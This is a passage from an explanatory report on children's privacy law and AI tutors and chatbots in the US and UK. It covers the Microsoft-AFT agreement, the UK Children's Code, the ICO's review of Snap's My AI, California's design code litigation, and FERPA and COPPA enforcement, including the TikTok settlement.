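- In 2021 the FTC removed a program for the first time. Its staff had warned the operator, Aristotle, that it might not be monitoring its members adequately, and Aristotle withdrew.

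In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues used automated tests to record the data sent by 5,855 free Android apps for children. More than half potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of third-party SDKs. About 19% sent identifiers or other personal information to SDKs whose terms prohibited their use in children's apps. Apps with safe harbor certification did not appear much better than the rest.

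The FTC kept the programs in 2025 but required them to disclose more. They must now publish lists of their members and certified products, and report complaints and disciplinary action to the FTC. Every three years, they must also tell the FTC what technology they use to assess members, which should expose any program that only reads privacy policies. Parents can check whether a tutoring product is really certified, but they still can't see how it earned its certificate.

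### Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union

On September 9, 2026, Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, announced an agreement on AI in schools. According to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), Microsoft's formal partner is the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher training organisation that the AFT created in 2025 in a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft therefore helps fund the organisation that is supposed to hold it to its promises.

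The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars Microsoft from using students' or educators' data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The ban covers data Microsoft collected earlier and continues after the agreement ends. Unlike California's AB 1159, it also covers de-identified data, so Microsoft could not strip the names from students' essays and train on them. It also could not use the essays to create artificial examples.

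There are two exceptions. Microsoft may use the minimum data necessary to detect and prevent harm, which includes improving a filter that looks for signs of self-harm or grooming. It may also use de-identified technical data about how its products run for "product improvements", but not to train generative models.

The agreement's narrow scope is a larger weakness than these exceptions. It covers only generative AI products that Microsoft designs and markets primarily for education and supplies under an agreement with the school. It expressly excludes general-purpose productivity, communication, search and cloud products, even if schools license them. On a plain reading, it would not cover AI features in the ordinary versions of Word or Teams. California dropped a similar "primarily" test from its student privacy law the day after the announcement, because the test had left widely used products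 outside the law.

The exclusion also matters further down the supply chain. If the company behind the girl's tutor rented its model from Microsoft's cloud service, the agreement would not cover her chats, because her district has no contract with Microsoft for the tutor. It would not have covered Ed either, even though Ed's prompts went through a Microsoft service.

A district can enforce the promises once it adds them to its own contract. K-12 Dive reports that districts have been able to do this since November 1 without renegotiating the rest of the contract. The district can then cancel the contract if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also seek whatever damages the contract allows, presumably subject to any cap on Microsoft's liability. The Academy can also enforce the agreement and, after giving Microsoft a chance to correct a breach, publicly withdraw its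 recognition.

The agreement gives parents no right to enforce it, although the AFT said in its announcement that it "Hands Parents and Educators Control". The girl's mother would have to persuade the district to add the terms to its contract and then to enforce them. Microsoft can leave the agreement with 60 days' notice, though promises already written into a district's contract should remain binding.

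A breach of the training ban by Microsoft would also be hard to detect. On request, a senior officer must sign an annual statement to the Academy that Microsoft did not train on the data. The required outside certifications cover security, privacy and management systems. They could uncover poor controls, but nobody outside the company has to inspect the training data.

An appendix contains a clause that looks legally awkward, because it makes the school responsible for any notice and parental consent that COPPA requires when Microsoft acts on the school's behalf. The FTC objected when Edmodo shifted its COPPA duties onto schools. Microsoft's position is stronger than Edmodo's because the agreement bars advertising and requires the company to explain its products to schools and families. But a contract cannot remove whatever duties COPPA places on Microsoft.

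Even with these gaps, the agreement, unlike FERPA, gives districts a specific ban on training that they can enforce against the developer. Its wider effect depends on whether other companies make similar agreements. Sparks reported in September that the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims* reports that four pupils in Spokane, Washington, have brought a proposed class action accusing Microsoft of unlawfully collecting and profiting from students' data. The court has not ruled on their claims.

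### What audits of classroom AI have found

Contracts and certificates record what a company promises, so researchers have begun to check what the products do. The most detailed study is *A Child Rights Audit of GenAI in EdTech* (2025), from the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics. It covers five generative AI tools used by children in the UK, including Grammarly, a writing assistant, and MagicSchool AI, a set of tools for teachers and pupils. The researchers used the products, read the policies, consulted experts and others, and compared the results with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

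The audit of five tools raised concerns about privacy, commercial exploitation, safety and the information children receive. According to Sigalapalli and colleagues, the auditors saw trackers start during use and a chatbot give unsafe answers, neither of which a privacy policy would have revealed. Five tools are too few to show how common these problems are, and a company can change its product soon after an audit.

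The automated screening by Sigalapalli and colleagues covered many more tools in much less depth. It rated 33 of their 57 policies non-compliant and the other 24 partially compliant, with an average score of 43.7 out of 100. The software scored each policy in two ways, and the results differed most clearly on transparency. The policies averaged 6.1 out of 10 when the software searched for expected words, but 3.3 when a language model judged whether a child could understand the explanations. The researchers picked the policies by hand, so the results do not represent the whole market, and the software did not read the 12 longest policies in full.

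Neither method would have caught Ed's main fault. An auditor who types "Hello" into a chatbot can read its reply and record what her device sends, but she cannot see the grades the vendor's server adds to the prompt before passing it to the model provider. Someone would have to inspect the server's code or logs to find that, and the vendor controls both. A district that wants them inspected therefore has to secure that right in the contract before it hands over any data.

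## Design duties under the UK Children's Code

Contracts and parental consent both depend on someone outside the company, such as a district official or a parent, spotting a problem and having the power to refuse. The Children's Code instead places duties on the company that designs the service. Under COPPA, once a parent consents, the company may do most of what its notice described. Under the Code, a company has to give British children protective settings by default, collect little data and justify how it uses what it collects, whatever they or their parents have agreed to.

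The company may still need consent as a lawful basis for processing a child's data, and the child can change many of the settings herself. But the company is responsible for the default settings and for any pressure it puts on her to change them.

### What the standards would require of a chatbot

The ICO wrote the Code's 15 standards with social media, games and connected toys in mind. Addae and colleagues note that the Code sets out principles but gives engineers less practical guidance. Applying it to the British girl's home chatbot, which remembers her past conversations and adapts to her, therefore takes some interpretation.

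The Code requires companies to make the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in design, an idea taken from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A company may still make money from a child, but it has to weigh her interests seriously against its own. For example, a stored note that she finds fractions hard saves her from explaining it again, while a note that she chats longest when she is upset mostly helps a company that wants longer sessions, and the company would struggle to defend keeping it.

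Before launching the memory feature, the company must carry out an impact assessment that describes what the feature stores and who receives it, explains why the company needs the data, identifies the risks to children of different ages, and sets out measures to reduce them. The Code sorts children into five age bands. A 12-year-old who registered as 14 would be placed in the band for ages 13 to 15, so even a careful company would write its explanations for someone older than her.

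Settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason for a different default. For a chatbot, this most naturally means that the company may not train models on a child's chats unless she switches training on. In 2025, OpenAI trained on users' chats unless they opted out, which is hard to reconcile with that reading, at least for users it knew or predicted to be under 18. Memory should probably be off by default too, though the Code, unlike California's SB 1119, lets the child turn it on herself.

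The data minimisation standard limits what the company collects and requires it to offer separate choices for separate parts of the service. A single "personalisation" switch covering memory, location and advertising would not meet the standard. Storing every transcript indefinitely to remember a handful of facts probably wouldn't either, since the company could save the facts and delete the rest.

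UK law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests, behaviour or health. A chatbot that infers from months of chats that a child is anxious about school is certainly profiling her, but rereading the current conversation to answer her next question hardly counts. The Code requires companies to keep profiling off by default unless there is a compelling reason not to, and to protect children from its harmful effects. The ICO accepts that some services cannot work without profiling. A tutor that adjusts to each pupil's level has a good claim to that exception. A general chatbot's claim is weaker because it can explain photosynthesis without knowing anything about a child's moods.

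Finally, the company may not use nudge techniques to lead children to provide unnecessary data or turn off privacy protections. A typical example is a large, bright "yes" button beside a small grey "no". A chatbot can apply the same pressure in conversation, for instance by telling the girl that it could be a better friend if it remembered her. An inspector can find a misleading button by looking at the screen, but the model composes its sentences afresh each time, so finding manipulative ones would require testing how it responds when children decline.

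### Legal force and the 2025 Act

The ICO can enforce the Code only through data protection law, so a company that leaves memory on by default can argue that it complies with the UK GDPR in some other way. But both the ICO and the courts must take the Code into account where it is relevant.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the design duties a firmer basis. The law firm DLA Piper explains that section 81 amends Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their services. When they design this protection, online services that children are likely to use must now consider "children's higher protection matters". These include how best to protect and support children who use the service, and how children's needs differ by age. Following the Code helps a company comply with this requirement.

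Companies now have a legal duty to take these considerations into account, rather than just guidance to do so, but they can still consider them and choose a weak default. The maximum fine for breaching Article 25 alone is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is the lower of the UK GDPR's two limits on fines. The limit for breaching the law's basic principles, such as fairness and data minimisation, is about twice as high, so the ICO has good reason to pursue a badly designed service under those principles as well.

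The Code covers the British girl's home chatbot more clearly than her homework tutor. Under the ICO's guidance on education technology, the Code applies to a company that influences how and why pupils' data is used, for example for its own product development, but not to one that handles the data solely on a school's instructions. This gives the tutor company a reason to do less with the data. But if the company stays outside the Code, the school has to insist on protective defaults, and schools do not always assess what they buy. In July 2024 the ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for introducing facial recognition for canteen payments without first carrying out an impact assessment. Ministers promised a separate code for education technology while the 2025 Act was going through Parliament.

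### Snap's My AI

The ICO's most detailed public examination of a chatbot under these rules concerned My AI, which Snap built into its messaging app, Snapchat. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) puts Snapchat's UK audience at 21 million monthly users.

According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, then released My AI to paying subscribers on February 27 and to all UK users on April 19. While only subscribers had access, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily UK users but about 25.5% of daily active subscribers.

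Snap's chatbot, My AI, ran on OpenAI's technology. Snap sent OpenAI each message along with the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user was under 18, and the user's city if they shared their location. By November 2023 Snap was also sending "Memories", which were summaries of past conversations. When Snap's software detected that a user might want to buy something, Snap passed the message to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement to go with the reply.

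Snap dated its first impact assessment February 24, three days before the launch, and produced three more versions by May 26. The ICO asked to see the assessment in May, but Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO then issued a formal demand and received complete copies of all four versions in early June.

The assessments rated likelihood and severity in one word each, without giving reasons. They described the risks as "compounded" for teenagers, but the first two versions, which Snap wrote before the two stages of the launch, proposed no extra measures to protect teenagers. The first three versions relied on an opening notice that told users not to share sensitive information, but Snap later removed that instruction.

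In all four versions, Snap also rated the remaining risk to 13- to 17-year-olds as "high" and marked it "accepted". If a company's assessment shows that a high risk will remain, UK law requires the company to consult the ICO before it uses personal data, but Snap had not done so.

On October 6, 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice provisionally finding that Snap had broken the law on both assessment and consultation. It proposed ordering Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a new assessment. Snap submitted a fifth version of its assessment on November 22. The ICO held a hearing in December, a step that Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*, a law firm's analysis, calls somewhat unusual. The ICO closed the case on May 21, 2024, without a fine or an order.

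The ICO decided against issuing the proposed order mainly because Snap's fifth assessment met the legal requirements. The assessment traced the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, and gave a retention period for each type. Snap also considered how a chatbot differs from a search engine, rated seven general risks, explained how its safeguards reduced each one, and recorded the alternatives it had rejected. It then went through all 15 of the Code's standards for teenage users. The order would have required a new assessment, and Snap had now produced one, so the ICO saw no grounds to issue the order.

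On consultation, the ICO accepted Snap's explanation that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive said that Snap had judged the risk "medium" before the launch, but that someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed the error in three later versions. The ICO remarked that Snap had called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", yet had made an error of this importance four times.

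When the ICO closed the case, it found the assessment adequate as of November 22 but made no final ruling on whether Snap had broken the law by launching My AI with the earlier assessments. It also did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or could justify keeping conversations for the life of the account. Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" about what they told My AI than about what they typed into other services. The ICO treated this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but declined to say whether the conclusion was right. Children later told Common Sense Media that they had discussed personal problems with AI, which suggests that Snap's conclusion was optimistic, though these children were younger and lived in another country.

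### Impact assessments as a control

The threat of an order led Snap to make some changes to My AI. Snap put its warning about sensitive information back into the opening notice in December 2023, and by February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. The assessment also gave the ICO an overview of the data that it could not have got from a privacy policy, and revealed gaps in Snap's reasoning.

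But the law requires an adequate assessment before the data use begins, and the ICO received one almost nine months after the launch. Children used My AI throughout that period. Snap wrote an adequate assessment in less than seven weeks once it faced an order, which suggests that it could have done so before the launch. In its closing statement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told other companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market, but Snap's experience gave them little reason to hurry. The ICO has since been stricter with companies that had no assessment at all, fining MediaLab and Reddit.

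A more basic problem is that the ICO judged how thoroughly Snap had reasoned, not whether its safeguards worked. Snap concluded that its safeguards reduced from "high" to "low" the risk that teenagers would misunderstand how My AI used their data, but the ICO mentions no test in its decision of whether they understood the revised notice. A company can write a detailed account of a safeguard that does very little, and outsiders cannot easily challenge it because UK law does not require companies to publish their assessments. Regulators could address much of this by requiring a public summary and evidence for the most important claims, such as a trial in which 13-year-olds read the notice and explain it.

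The ICO does not appear to have published a comparable decision on a children's chatbot since. In February 2026 it opened investigations into X and xAI over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Those investigations may show whether the ICO will test the safeguards themselves.

### Whether the Code changed products

The best-known attempt to measure the Code's effects is *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), which Steve Wood wrote for the Digital Futures for Children centre. Wood found 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. They announced 42 of these in 2021, more than in any other year and the year of the Code's deadline.

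Some of the changes from 2021 match the standards closely. Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s, and for under-18s in some countries. YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. These changes matter more than further advice to parents because they protect children who never change their settings.

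The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Code caused the changes. In 2021, UK and EU legislators were also drafting broader online safety laws, and the US Congress was questioning the same companies about children. Companies seldom named a particular law as the reason for their changes, and they made many of them worldwide, which leaves no unaffected group of countries for comparison. A company may also bring forward a change it had already planned, or save several for one announcement.

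The count gives a new help page the same weight as a new default, and it records what companies announced rather than what their products did. It covers four very large companies that regulators watch closely, so it provides little evidence about small apps. Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the ICO when it produced the Code, which gave him unusual knowledge of the subject and an interest in the result. A stronger study would have recorded the default settings and data flows of a large sample of apps before and after the deadline, in the UK and elsewhere.

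The case that the Code influenced chatbots is even weaker. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s and OpenAI's parental controls both followed lawsuits by American parents whose children had died by suicide. The Code may have given the companies a model for some of their safeguards, but the lawsuits are a more likely reason for the timing.

### California's copy and the First Amendment

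California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, modelling it on the UK Code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. A federal judge blocked it in 2023 and, as Courthouse News reported, blocked it again in March 2025. The state appealed both times, and each time the appeals court lifted most of the order but left important parts of the law blocked.

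California required companies to complete impact assessments that covered, among other things, whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. In the first appeal, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The state was making companies give an opinion on which lawful material might harm children, then pressing them to restrict it. A government that regulates speech because of its content must usually show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work, and California could not show this.

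ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the ruling and noted that privacy rules unrelated to content often survive such challenges. An assessment limited to where a child's chats go, how long the company keeps them and who can read them would therefore be more likely to survive.

That distinction is awkward for chatbots because their main risks include what they tell a child. The first of the seven risks in Snap's fifth assessment was that My AI might give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers. An assessment that satisfied the ICO could therefore contain analysis that California may not require. A state might argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output was protected, but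 the parties later settled, which left the question open.

The Ninth Circuit decided the second appeal, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, on March 12, 2026. This time the obstacle was vagueness, because the Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. California had copied several of the Code's standards almost word for word. Its law banned profiling children by default, collecting or keeping unnecessary data, and reusing data for another purpose, with exceptions if a company could show a compelling reason that the practice was in "the best interests of children". It also banned using data in ways that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, along with a related set of manipulative designs known as dark patterns.

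California argued that family courts routinely apply a "best interests" test. The Ninth Circuit answered that a family court judges one child's circumstances on detailed evidence, while a company would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its product. The judges also asked whether "materially detrimental" included lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users might be liable because of one child's reaction, and an intentional violation carried a penalty of up to $7,500 per affected child. The court kept these provisions blocked.

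The same words work better in the UK because they are flexible standards there. A British company that is unsure what "best interests" requires can consult the ICO's guidance, and the ICO has to prove a breach of data protection law before it fines anyone. California turned these standards into prohibitions with penalties but did not add the definitions needed to make them clear.

The rest of the law fared better, mostly because of how NetChoice brought its case. It asked the court to strike down the provisions in general, not just as they applied to particular companies. To win such a case, a challenger has to show the full range of a law's uses and prove that too many are unconstitutional. NetChoice focused on companies that publish content and did not address the state's examples of ride-hailing, ticketing and payment services that children might also use. The court therefore lifted the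 order blocking the rule that companies must either estimate users' ages or give everyone children's protections. It did not declare that rule constitutional, and NetChoice can try again with better evidence. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that California agreed to hold off enforcement when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge, so the law may stay unenforced for some time.

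### The redrafted state laws

Other states have tried to avoid California's mistakes. Maryland's 2024 law keeps the impact assessment but defines children's best interests by listing harms, such as material physical or financial harm. Vermont's and Nebraska's 2025 laws drop the assessment. Vermont instead requires companies to ensure that their designs and data use do not cause certain foreseeable harms to minors, including discrimination and compulsive use. Wilson Sonsini's *South Carolina Becomes Fifth State* describes the newest and in some ways harshest of these laws. Under it, a company can owe three times the damage it causes, and its officers can be personally liable for wilful violations.

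| State | Passed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2022 | Assessment, data-use and dark-pattern rules blocked; the rest back before the trial court |
| Maryland | 2024 | In effect while NetChoice's lawsuit continues |
| Nebraska | 2025 | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Vermont | 2025 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027; NetChoice sued in November 2026 |
| South Carolina | 2026 | Took effect on signature in February 2026; NetChoice has sued |

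Lawyers disagree about how much the new wording helps. Holland & Knight warned after the March ruling that the terms the court found vague also appear in other states' codes. EPIC replies in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use them, and that California could delete its "best interests" language without losing much, because that phrase appears only in exceptions. Ariel Fox Johnson, who advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting California, likewise treats the decision as a drafting guide in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about those three states, but Maryland still relies on "best interests", and Holland & Knight reports that challengers now also attack terms such as "compulsive usage".

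In November 2025, a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss NetChoice's challenge to the Maryland Kids Code, finding that NetChoice had adequately alleged violations of the First and Fourteenth Amendments and a conflict with federal law (Perkins Coie's *NetChoice Challenge of Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward*). In July 2026, he let NetChoice add a claim that the law burdens trade between states, because websites might have to collect data on where users live or apply Maryland's rules elsewhere (MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026)). Neither ruling decided whether the law is constitutional.

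MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge blocked the age verification and parental consent rules in Nebraska's Parental Rights in Social Media Act. The order did not concern the state's design code, but it suggests that a state may find it easier to defend rules about how a company handles a child's data than rules about whether the child may open an account.

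Vermont's case will test the redrafted approach most directly. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade group, objects to a duty to use "proportionate" age checks and says the state attorney general's final rules of October 2026 failed to make that duty clear. It argues that companies will collect sensitive data from everyone to be safe. NetChoice also claims that the law's limits on using information about minors would stop websites from finding and removing underage accounts. If that reading is correct, Vermont has a drafting problem that the UK avoided, because the ICO lets companies use children's data to identify those too young for a service.

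## What the enforcement record shows

The redrafted state design codes are too new to have much of an enforcement record. FERPA, COPPA and UK data protection law have been in force for years, and they differ widely in who can bring a case, how often anyone does, and what happens to a company or school that loses.

### Who acts, how often and how fast

Only the US government enforces FERPA, mainly through the Education Department. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce COPPA, and when the FTC seeks a penalty, the Justice Department usually goes to court on its behalf. American families who sue have to rely on state laws and wiretapping laws, as in the Naviance case. In the UK, the ICO can fine companies, and people can claim compensation in court. But in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court made it very hard to bring one claim for millions of users, because each user generally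 has to show damage.

The FTC has brought between 40 and 50 COPPA cases since 2000, or fewer than two a year. If it picked its targets at random from the roughly 6,140 operators subject to the Rule, an operator's chance of facing a case in a given year would be less than one in 3,000.

| Case | Law | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami University, 2002 | FERPA | None | Court barred the release of disciplinary records |
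| California Department of Education, 2026 | FERPA | None | Education Department demanded policy changes |
| Musical.ly, 2019 | COPPA | $5.7 million | Delete children's data; some reporting duties until 2029 |
| YouTube, 2019 | COPPA | $170 million | Let channels label children's videos |
| Kurbo, 2022 | COPPA | $1.5 million | Destroy data and models |
| Epic Games (*Fortnite*), 2022 | COPPA | $275 million | Turn off voice and text chat by default for minors |
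| Edmodo, 2023 | COPPA | $6 million, suspended | Stop using schools to obtain parents' consent; delete models |
| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | COPPA | $25 million | Delete inactive children's profiles |
| Cognosphere (*Genshin Impact*), 2025 | COPPA | $20 million | Block purchases by under-16s without a parent's consent |
| Disney, 2025 | COPPA | $10 million | Review the label on each video |
| Apitor, 2025 | COPPA | $500,000, suspended | Check other companies' code |
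| Illuminate, 2025–26 | FTC Act and state laws | $5.1 million | Run a security program; delete unneeded data |
| TikTok, 2026 | COPPA | $300 million, plus $100 million if a court ends the 2019 order | None announced |
| TikTok, 2023 | UK data protection law | £12.7 million | None |
| Snap (My AI), 2024 | UK data protection law | None | ICO closed the case after a new assessment |
| MediaLab, 2026 | UK data protection law | £247,590 | None |
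| Reddit, 2026 | UK data protection law | £14.47 million | None |

The COPPA cases in the table brought in about $807 million, excluding suspended penalties and TikTok's conditional $100 million. TikTok, Epic Games and YouTube paid 92% of that. Edmodo and Apitor paid nothing because they could not afford to, so the threat of a large penalty mainly applies to large companies. For a startup that sells a homework tutor, an order restricting what it can do with data probably matters more than a fine.

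Cases often take years. The FTC sent Amazon its first formal demand for information about Alexa almost four years before the settlement. Illuminate's order became final more than four years after the hacker broke into its systems. At that pace, an AI company that misused children's chats in 2024 might face an order in 2028, by which time it would have replaced its model several times.

### Why nobody has lost funding under FERPA

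The Education Department cannot fine a school for breaking FERPA. Its main sanction is to withhold federal money. The Congressional Research Service explains that the department first investigates and sends the school its findings. If the school broke the law because of a policy or practice, the department lists what the school must change and gives it a reasonable time to comply. The department can withhold payments, order the school to stop, or end its eligibility for funds only if the school still refuses, so a school that changes its practice when told to loses no federal money.

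The department appears never to have cut off a school's funds over FERPA. One reason is that schools have usually agreed to comply. Another is that a cutoff would hurt pupils. Federal money makes up roughly a tenth of US public schools' revenue, and much of it pays for teaching poor pupils and pupils with disabilities. If the girl's district let the tutor company misuse her essay, cutting the district's funds would hurt her and her classmates more than the company.

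The government can also sue. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Miami University, in Ohio, from releasing students' disciplinary records, which a newspaper had requested. Such suits are rare, and the public record shows none over a school's dealings with a technology vendor.

Families sued to enforce FERPA themselves until the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that they could not. John Doe, a pseudonym, was a student at Gonzaga, a private university in Washington State, and planned to become a teacher. A university employee overheard a conversation suggesting that he had committed sexual misconduct, looked into it, and discussed it with the state agency that certifies teachers. Gonzaga then refused to give him the statement of good character he needed. He sued under several laws, and the jury's award included $450,000 for the FERPA violation.

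The Supreme Court threw out the FERPA part of the award. It reasoned that FERPA bars the Secretary of Education from funding schools with a forbidden "policy or practice", and that Congress had not clearly given students a right they could enforce in court. The Court added that Congress had created an office to handle complaints, which suggested that it did not want thousands of judges interpreting the law differently. The two dissenting justices thought FERPA's repeated references to the "rights" of parents and students were clear enough. After the decision, families' only federal remedy was to complain to the Department of Education.

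Auditors later found this remedy barely worked. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Office of the Chief Privacy Officer's Processing of Family Educational Rights* (2018) examined how the department handled complaints up to September 2017. Officials estimated they were about two years behind but could not say how many complaints they had received. The auditors thought the true backlog might be much longer. They also found the privacy office had shelved some complaints that needed investigation and generally took complaints in the order they arrived, regardless of how serious they were. The office got permission in 2015 to hire more staff, but assigned most of them to training and guidance.

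The office had 285 open investigations at the end of that period, as Herold (2018) reported in *Inspector General Blasts Ed. Dept. on FERPA Enforcement*. It had closed 24 cases during the year, after an average of two years each, according to K-12 Dive. In another 31 cases, the investigation was finished but the paperwork was not. At that rate, clearing the open cases would have taken more than ten years, even excluding those 31.

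The department reduced the backlog partly by conducting fewer formal investigations. Career Education Review's *Department Announces New Approach to FERPA Enforcement* describes the department's decision, after the audit, that its regulations did not require it to formally investigate every complaint. In a follow-up letter to Congress, Bruce (2022), then the department's inspector general, reported that the office had significantly reduced the backlog and was handling about a third of open complaints informally. For example, it might mediate between a parent and a school, or help a school that had released a record by accident. That seems a sensible use of 11 caseworkers responsible for every school and college that received department funding.

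The larger weakness is that the office relies on complaints. In May 2022, it had only two open investigations that it had started itself. A parent must complain within 180 days of when she learned, or should have learned, of the violation, and must allege specific facts. This is feasible for a parent whose school refuses to show her a file, but much harder for one who does not know that a model provider exists or what it does with her daughter's chats.

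### The turn to parents' access

Since 2025 the U.S. Department of Education has been much more active, but on a different issue, parents' access to their children's records. Along with sending its March 2025 letter on gender plans, it opened investigations of the state education departments in California and Maine, warned that schools could lose federal funds, and told its privacy office to clear a renewed backlog of complaints.

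In January 2026, after a ten-month investigation, the U.S. Department of Education found that California's education department had broken FERPA by pressuring school officials to conceal pupils' gender transitions. The federal department demanded several corrective actions in its findings letter, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

California sued the U.S. Department of Education on February 11 (Walsh, 2026, *California Sues Ed. Dept. in Clash Over Gender Disclosures to Parents*). In its complaint, the State of California (2026) argues that it had twice told districts in writing that parents could see all education records covered by FERPA. It adds that the federal department had told districts that FERPA does not require them to volunteer information. On the day of the lawsuit, the California Department of Education told districts in its *Further Update Regarding FERPA*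 (2026) that parents who ask to see a gender support plan may do so, even if the school keeps it in a separate file.

In June, a federal appeals court held that some of the state's laws probably violate parents' constitutional rights. The U.S. Department of Education has since asked California and Washington State to explain immediately how they will change their policies. It does not appear to have withheld any money from either state over FERPA.

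The dispute suggests that the funding threat has some force when the department presses it. It also shows how much FERPA enforcement depends on the priorities of the department's leaders, since only the department can bring a case. None of these investigations is about what a technology company does with pupils' data.

### TikTok from 2019 to 2026

COPPA's longest-running case began with Musical.ly, an app for sharing short videos set to music. The app launched in 2014 and asked for personal and contact details at registration. According to PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026), it had a tab until October 2016 that listed other users within 50 miles, whom a user could follow and message. The app began asking new users' ages only in July 2017. ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, bought Musical.ly that December and merged the app into TikTok in August 2018.

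The government sued Musical.ly on February 27, 2019, and filed an agreed settlement with the complaint. It alleged that many of the app's users were under 13, that the company had received thousands of complaints from parents, and that it had neither obtained parents' consent nor deleted children's data when parents asked. The $5.7 million penalty was then the largest the FTC had obtained in a children's privacy case.

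The order a judge entered that March went well beyond the penalty. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*, lists its main terms. The company had to obey COPPA, delete the data of existing underage users, notify the government of corporate changes for ten years and keep compliance records. The government could demand further reports under penalty of perjury and question employees, and could gather evidence without first asking the court. The order also bound the company's successors, so it applied to TikTok.

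In August 2024 the government sued again, claiming that TikTok had knowingly let children create ordinary accounts and interact with adults since 2019 (CBS News, *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims*, 2026). It also alleged that TikTok collected extensive data from these children and ignored parents' requests to delete it, and that staff spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government accused TikTok of violating both COPPA and the 2019 order. The alleged violations had therefore continued for about five years under an order meant to prevent them.

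The two sides settled on August 21, 2026. The companies agreed to pay $300 million at once and another $100 million if a court sets aside the 2019 order, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026). There was no finding of liability. The department praised changes that TikTok had already made but announced no new duties, as Sasipornkarn (2026) also noted in *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case*.

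The same day, the government asked the court to cancel the order, and TikTok agreed. On September 18, Judge George Wu tentatively ruled against the request. He wrote that without more detail about TikTok's changes, he "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy" (quoted in Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing three days later, he said he would not end the order just because the government wanted him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

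MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that the judge rejected the whole $400 million deal. That seems wrong, because the request before him concerned only the 2019 order and the first $300 million did not depend on it. The tentative ruling allowed the government to ask again with better evidence.

### What $100 million would buy

TikTok agreed to pay $100 million for release from the order, about 17 times the original penalty, as Constantin (2026) calculated in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*. With roughly two and a half years of supervision left, that comes to about $40 million a year. TikTok either finds the order very burdensome or values being free of the risk that comes with it.

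If TikTok breaks COPPA while the order is in force, the government can ask the court to hold it in contempt. Without the order, COPPA would still apply, but the government would have to start a new case, and the last one took two years to settle. TikTok would also be free of the order's record-keeping duties, and the government would lose its right to demand sworn reports.

The government made a serious argument for giving this up. TikTok's US business now belongs mainly to American investors, and ByteDance holds 19.9%. The new company had no part in what Musical.ly did between 2014 and 2018, and it must obey COPPA like any other company. The motion also relied on a sworn statement by a TikTok employee, who described an age check for every new user and software that scans profiles, captions and direct messages for signs that a user is under 13, followed by two rounds of human review. She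 said the company bans tens of thousands of suspected underage users.

But PPC Land notes that the statement includes no estimate of how many children remain on TikTok or how often the software wrongly flags teenagers. A court would need both numbers to judge whether supervision is still necessary. The argument about new owners is also weaker than it looks, because orders bind successors to prevent a company from shedding its duties by reorganising.

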